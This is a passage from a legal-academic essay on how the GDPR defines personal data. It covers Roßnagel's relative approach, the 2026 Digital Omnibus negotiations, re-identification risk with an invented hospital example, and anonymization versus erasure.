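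Supporters saw this as correcting an overextended law. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research organization, said that the GDPR had become a "law of everything" in the digital economy and that the proposal would tie it to realistic risks of identification. *Reformimpulse EU Digital Acquis*, from the Munich chamber of commerce (IHK München), also rejects a zero-risk reading of the GDPR. The German Bar Association (DAV) welcomed several other parts of the package but saw no compelling need to change the definition.

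Roßnagel's article predates the proposal, so any comparison with his view is an inference. The proposal's sentences about other people's knowledge and an organization's own means agree with his account of the user. Its sentence about later recipients seems to conflict with his view that a controller who discloses data must take the recipients' means into account. The accompanying recital went further. If an organization that could identify nobody passed the information to one that could, the information would be personal data only for the recipient.

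Suppose the university institute, which cannot identify any patient, sells its file to the advertising firm. The GDPR would apply to the firm under the Commission's wording, but apparently not to the sale. On Roßnagel's reading of the vehicle number case, the institute would be disclosing personal data. His position is more convincing here because the institute's decision to sell creates the risk.

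The EU's data protection authorities opposed the new definition in a joint opinion of 11 February 2026. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that they wanted a definition to state what personal data are rather than what they are not, and expected the negative wording to increase legal uncertainty. They also did not want the Commission to decide through implementing acts when pseudonymized data stop being personal, because that determines where data protection law applies. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* quotes the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as warning that the change would "significantly narrow" the concept of personal data. Germany's consumer federation, vzbv, demanded that the legislature drop the new definition and stay within the Court of Justice's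 case law.

Not all of these objections apply to Roßnagel's version of the relative approach. He also relies on the court's case law, and he holds senders responsible for what recipients can do. The objection to implementing acts even fits his view, since general technical criteria could hardly account for the circumstances of each case.

The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, removed the new definition and Article 41a in their first compromise text. They then worked on separate rules for pseudonymization. The Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of 22 June, reversed the Commission's position on later recipients. Under its Recital 27a, impersonal data may become personal for both the sender and the recipient when the sender makes them available to someone who can identify the people concerned. This is very close to Roßnagel's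 reading of the vehicle number case. The draft would also have the European Data Protection Board issue an opinion on effective techniques for pseudonymization and anonymization, but controllers would still have to show that others cannot re-identify people.

Business-minded critics were disappointed. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that the Council was moving substance from the law into its recitals and giving more power to regulators whose strict interpretations had made reform necessary. A compromise of 3 September moved somewhat in their direction. According to *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026), it provided that pseudonymized data are not personal for an organization that cannot identify the individual, but left the general definition unchanged.

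On 21 October 2026 the Council agreed on its negotiating position, which keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and adds provisions on pseudonymization. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Negotiations between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament settles its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. The definition that Roßnagel had interpreted was therefore still in force in December 2026.

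## Re-identification and the limits of anonymization

Roßnagel's test applies under the existing definition of personal data, but its result can change as it becomes easier to link data to people. Like others, he conceded that engineers probably can't rule out re-identification altogether. The Artikel-29-Datenschutzgruppe (2014), the EDPB's predecessor, examined the effectiveness and limits of anonymization techniques, particularly the remaining risk of identification. According to *Rechtliche Folgen und Risiken der De-Anonymisierung* (2024), some risk always remains, and uncertainty about its legal consequences is one reason organizations don't make full use of anonymization.

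### How a group shrinks to one person

One group in the hospital's table of totals consisted of 46 women in their sixties with heart failure. Suppose the hospital adds one attribute at a time to give researchers more useful detail. The figures are invented.

| Details in the table | Women who match |
|---|---|
| Sex, ten-year age band and diagnosis | 46 |
| The same, with 1958 as the year of birth | 5 |
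| The same, with admission in March | 2 |
| The same, with a stay from 3 to 11 March | 1 |

None of these details identifies anyone on its own, but combining a few of them does. Ten birth years and twelve months of admission give 120 combinations. If the 46 women fall into these at random, each has a (119/120)^45, or about 69%, chance of sharing her combination with none of the other 45. Roughly 32 women would therefore have a combination that no other woman in the group shares.

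Computer scientists call a table *k*-anonymous if everyone in it shares their identifying details with at least *k* − 1 others. The hospital could set *k* at ten and go back to broad age bands. But if everyone in a group has the same diagnosis, a neighbor who knows that a woman belongs to the group also knows her diagnosis, however large the group is. A stricter measure, *l*-diversity, therefore also requires the sensitive details within each group to vary. Another method, differential privacy, adds random errors to the answers to statistical queries, so that totals stay roughly right but individuals do not stand out.

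New data can make a previously safe table unsafe. Suppose the hospital updates its totals daily, and one day the 46 becomes 47. A colleague who knows that a woman of 63 went into the hospital that day can guess her diagnosis by comparing the two tables, although he couldn't have done so from either one alone.

Germany's research data center for health insurance data raises the same problem on a much larger scale. In *Datenschutzkonforme Weitergabe von Versichertendaten aus dem Forschungsdatenzentrum* (2022), Orak, Krempel and Appenzeller explained that the law provides for the center to hold data on about 70 million people, including their age, sex, place of residence and diagnosis codes that anyone can look up. Insurers supply the data under pseudonyms. A collection office replaces each pseudonym with a working number before passing the data to the center, and only a third body, the Robert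 Koch Institute, receives the list matching pseudonyms to working numbers. Researchers normally get anonymized totals. Before releasing anything, the center must check the specific risk that the recipient could re-identify people.

One person with a rare hereditary disease still feared identification and brought a constitutional complaint. In March 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to suspend parts of the law while the case was pending. The center was still under construction in 2022, so the complaint concerned a risk rather than an actual identification. But the fear is plausible, because if only forty people in Germany have a disease, age and place of residence will single out most of them.

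Orak and colleagues see a particular danger in recipients who already hold other data, especially if they keep the files long enough to benefit from later technology. They write that linking databases once took a disproportionate effort but now takes seconds. Citing Roßnagel and his Kassel colleague Christian Geminn, they add that the difficulty isn't confined to health data. These points support Roßnagel's concession, but they don't show how often re-identification succeeds. Judging how likely it is requires looking at the particular data and recipient.

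### The risk factors

Roßnagel names the following factors for this assessment:

- The quality of the anonymization technique and of the methods for undoing it. He thinks this is probably the most important factor, and the assessment has to include foreseeable technology.
- The effort and cost of identifying someone, compared with the objective interest in doing so.
- The harm that misuse could cause, and whether anyone could reverse it. Health data and data about vulnerable groups weigh more heavily here.
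- Who can get access to the data.
- What additional information the holder can lawfully use.
- The purpose. A single research project carries less risk than publication for any use.
- Limits on who uses the data and for how long, such as prompt deletion by a trustworthy body.
- The legal position. A right to demand identifying information raises the risk, while an effective ban on re-identification lowers it.

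The second factor seems to bring back the motives that Roßnagel excludes elsewhere, but the distinction works if "objective interest" means what anyone in the holder's position would gain. For example, an advertising firm gains from knowing who has heart failure, regardless of what its managers promise.

Roßnagel gives no weights or thresholds, so two careful assessors could disagree about the same file. US health law offers a simpler alternative, a list of 18 features that an organization must remove, including names, location details and social security numbers, according to Orak and colleagues. Anyone can check whether a hospital has followed such a list, but the list depends little on who receives the data and what they already know. Under US law, an organization can instead have an expert assess the risk, which is closer to Roßnagel's approach.

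### Medical research, AI training and open data

Roßnagel sets high requirements for medical research because the possible harm is very great, but the data must also remain useful. He therefore proposes controlling how the data are used as well as what they contain. A hospital could limit access to a single research group or a set period, or have researchers run their analyses in a closed data room without seeing any records. A trustee with special legal duties could supervise the release and use of the data, and a legal duty of research secrecy would add protection. With these controls, the hospital could keep exact dates of stay in the data, which would be too risky in a file that researchers could take away.

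For AI training, the harm depends on the system's purpose. If nobody can narrow that purpose down, Roßnagel assumes the potential harm is high. The risk also rises if the trained system could help identify people, or if its users could extract information about the people whose anonymized data was used to train it. He sees a particularly high risk in a market where companies buy anonymized data to train many systems for different purposes.

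Roßnagel suggests either that developers use the data only to train one or more specific systems and then delete the data, or that trustees keep the data and let developers train in protected rooms. Deletion protects less here than in an ordinary research project, because the trained system may still reproduce parts of the deleted data. Protected rooms have the same weakness if the developer takes the trained system away. Roßnagel's list of risks therefore implies that someone would have to test the system itself before its release, but his safeguards don't include this step.

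When a public authority publishes records as open data, anyone can download them from the internet. Roßnagel argues that the authority should assume the worst case about what users worldwide can find out, and consider how technology may develop over a long period. The authority can lower the risk by requiring users to identify themselves or by arranging for deletion, but the data are then no longer fully open.

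Official statistics are easier to anonymize because statistical offices have long experience in keeping groups large enough to prevent identification. Recipients should not use the figures in decisions about individuals, and statistical secrecy gives legal protection. The assessment of transfers abroad must include what foreign authorities can find out. They may store the data and identify people years later, so a finding of anonymity is valid only for a limited time. A reliable research institute in a country with adequate data protection poses less risk if it doesn't share the data and deletes it after the project.

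### Whether anonymizing needs a legal basis

Like Hansen, Roßnagel classifies anonymizing as processing under the GDPR. *Anonymisierung aus Sicht des Datenschutzes und des Datenschutzrechts* (Pohle and Hölzel, 2020) contains the same classification. The hospital therefore needs a legal basis to anonymize data. Roßnagel thinks the controller's legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f) will usually suffice, because anonymization seldom affects people's rights, or does so only slightly. In other cases a statute may require anonymization in the public interest.

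The legal scholars Thüsing and Rombey argued in 2021 that anonymization needs no legal basis. The GDPR's definition of processing gives examples such as collection, alteration and erasure, but doesn't mention anonymization. In their view, all these examples change how well a person is protected, while anonymization is neutral. They also object that requiring a legal basis could make a psychiatric diagnosis harder to anonymize than a shoe size, although the diagnosis needs more protection. This is because Article 9 prohibits the processing of health data with limited exceptions, none of which allows a general balancing of interests.

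The wording of Article 4(2) favors Roßnagel's view that anonymization is processing, since it covers any operation on personal data and lists only examples. Anonymization can also harm the person concerned, for instance when a patient needs her record as evidence in a lawsuit. Germany's federal data protection commissioner wrote in 2017 that anonymization was not processing, but later took the opposite position. The objection about health data is harder to answer. Roßnagel's 2024 discussion of the legal basis refers to Article 6 and special statutes, but not to Article 9. The scholars Hornung and Wagner would read Article 9 narrowly enough to exclude anonymization. Critics reply that the Court of Justice has no practice of narrowing EU legislation in this way.

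### Anonymizing instead of deleting

A controller who has to erase personal data may prefer to anonymize them and keep the rest. Roßnagel concludes in his opinion in Dierks and Roßnagel that anonymization doesn't fulfill the duty to erase under Article 17(1), because anonymization and erasure have different effects. Ieviņa (2022), in *Erasure and Anonymisation of Personal Data*, mistakenly lists the book among works that take the opposite view. Her article is more useful for the arguments she reports from Roßnagel's 2021 article on deletion in the *Zeitschrift für Datenschutz*.

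One argument against accepting anonymization as a substitute for erasure is that Article 17(3) lists the exceptions to the duty to erase, and anonymization in general isn't among them. If the legislature had wanted to allow the substitution, it would probably have said so there. The other main argument is that proper erasure ends the risk that someone will use the data against a person, while anonymization leaves a risk of re-identification. Anonymized data can go to any number of recipients, and this risk grows as the data spread and technology improves.

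Ieviņa, citing Roßnagel's 2013 article on big data among other sources, adds that anonymized data still describe how people live and behave, and that others can apply patterns from the data to the same people. Suppose the hospital's data show that women in their sixties who live alone return to hospital unusually often. An insurer could charge such a woman more without identifying anyone in the file. This harm doesn't depend on re-identification, so a test of identifiability cannot detect it. Erasing her data doesn't fully protect her either, because the pattern will probably remain in other people's data.

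Those who accept anonymization as a substitute for erasure point out that Article 17 covers only personal data, so there is nothing left to erase once only anonymous data remain. In one of Ieviņa's examples, an online shop deletes a customer's personal data but keeps the sales figures it needs for its annual accounts. Supporters also note that erasure, too, can leave a small risk that someone will restore the data. Ieviņa finds no clear answer in the GDPR on whether anonymization can replace erasure.

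Under Roßnagel's solution, a controller who anonymizes data before the duty to erase arises never incurs that duty, because the GDPR no longer applies to the data. A company that anonymizes its files on the last day it needs them may keep them in that form, but if it waits a day longer, it must erase everything. The risk to the people concerned is the same in both cases, so his argument about risk can't justify the difference. The rule works better against unlawful collection, where the duty to erase exists from the start and the collector has no earlier opportunity to anonymize. For research in the public interest, a duty to anonymize may replace the duty to erase if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it.

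### When anonymous data become personal again

According to Roßnagel, anonymized data stay outside the GDPR only as long as the facts that justified treating them as anonymous still hold. The data may become personal again if the holder learns something new, gains access to other people's knowledge or better technology, or drops a safeguard. The same can happen if the holder changes the purpose, merges the data with other data, passes them on or opens access to them.

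Suppose the university institute has a file that is anonymous in its hands, and two years later it buys location data for another project. The file is unchanged, but the institute can now match some of the hospital stays to phones. From then on, it needs a legal basis and must meet all the other duties of a controller.

Roßnagel therefore requires holders to check regularly whether their data are still anonymous and to document the result. Other writers derive a duty to monitor from the GDPR's rule on data protection by design, but mainly for those who anonymize, while Roßnagel extends it to those who only use anonymous data. A supervisory authority may investigate under Article 58(1) whether the conditions still hold. If they don't, it can order changes or impose a fine under Article 58(2).

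The legal basis for a duty to recheck anonymous data is unclear, because the regulation doesn't apply while the data are still anonymous. Roßnagel calls the holder a "potential" controller and derives the rules from the conditions for anonymity. It may be more accurate to describe rechecking as a precaution in the holder's own interest, since anyone who neglects it may end up processing personal data unlawfully without noticing. The power to investigate has a firmer basis, because an authority must be able to find out whether the law it enforces applies, but the authority can use this power only if it knows that someone holds the data.

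### A ban on re-identification

In 2021 Roßnagel and Geminn proposed an explicit ban on re-identification, backed by high fines, and wanted to make deliberate re-identification a criminal offense. The GDPR already prohibits much of it indirectly, since re-identifying people involves processing personal data, often without a legal basis. Roßnagel and Geminn also wanted to restrict the disclosure and further use of anonymized data, and to require holders to delete data they no longer need. These duties would fill a gap in the current law by applying while the data are still anonymous. They would also make more specific the precautionary rules that Roßnagel had called for some twenty years earlier.

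Roßnagel suggests Japan as a possible model. Its amended Act on the Protection of Personal Information defines anonymous data. According to Orak and colleagues, the reform also introduced standards for anonymization techniques, security requirements, duties to inform the public and a ban on combining different data sources. Data holders therefore still have duties after anonymization. The United Kingdom has had a rule against re-identification since 2018.

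A ban on re-identification needs exceptions, such as for researchers who have to contact a patient about a dangerous finding. It also has little effect on people outside the country or on those who expect to get away with it. Roßnagel's two conditions for an effective ban are deterrent penalties and a realistic chance of detection. The second is probably harder to meet. For example, an insurer that matches a customer to a hospital record and then rejects her application has no reason to tell her how it decided.

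### Copies that nobody can recall

Under Roßnagel's flexible test, data can stop being anonymous. A holder who uses them for a new purpose, sends them elsewhere or combines them with other data may lose the basis for assessing them as anonymous, and the GDPR then applies again. Many critics fear that a flexible test would let holders do all this with dangerous data while the authorities had no say, so they consider an extremely strict standard for anonymity the only safe course. Roßnagel replies that they treat anonymity as a permanent property of data.

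This works well for the closed data room, because the trustee knows who uses the data, can see when a condition changes and can end access. It also works fairly well for a file that the hospital sends to one institute under a contract, because an authority knows whom to question.

Rechecking is much weaker for published data. Roßnagel admits that an authority can take records off its website but can't enforce the deletion of copies that others have already downloaded or passed on. If someone with a copy later obtains the means to identify people, the GDPR may apply to that person, but data protection supervisors may not know that the copy exists. Rechecking helps a publisher decide whether to release the next version, and it may be enough for data that soon lose their sensitivity, but it can't protect people whose details are already circulating. A ban on re-identification has the same weakness,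 because violations are least likely to be detected when nobody knows who holds the copies.

Roßnagel's rules for open data take account of this by requiring publishers to assume the worst case over a long period. For publication, he therefore comes close to the strict standard his critics want for all anonymous data. Even that standard may not be enough, because a patient treated at twenty may live another seventy years, and nobody can foresee what re-identification methods will exist by then. A hospital publishing patient data would be wise to release only coarse totals for large groups.
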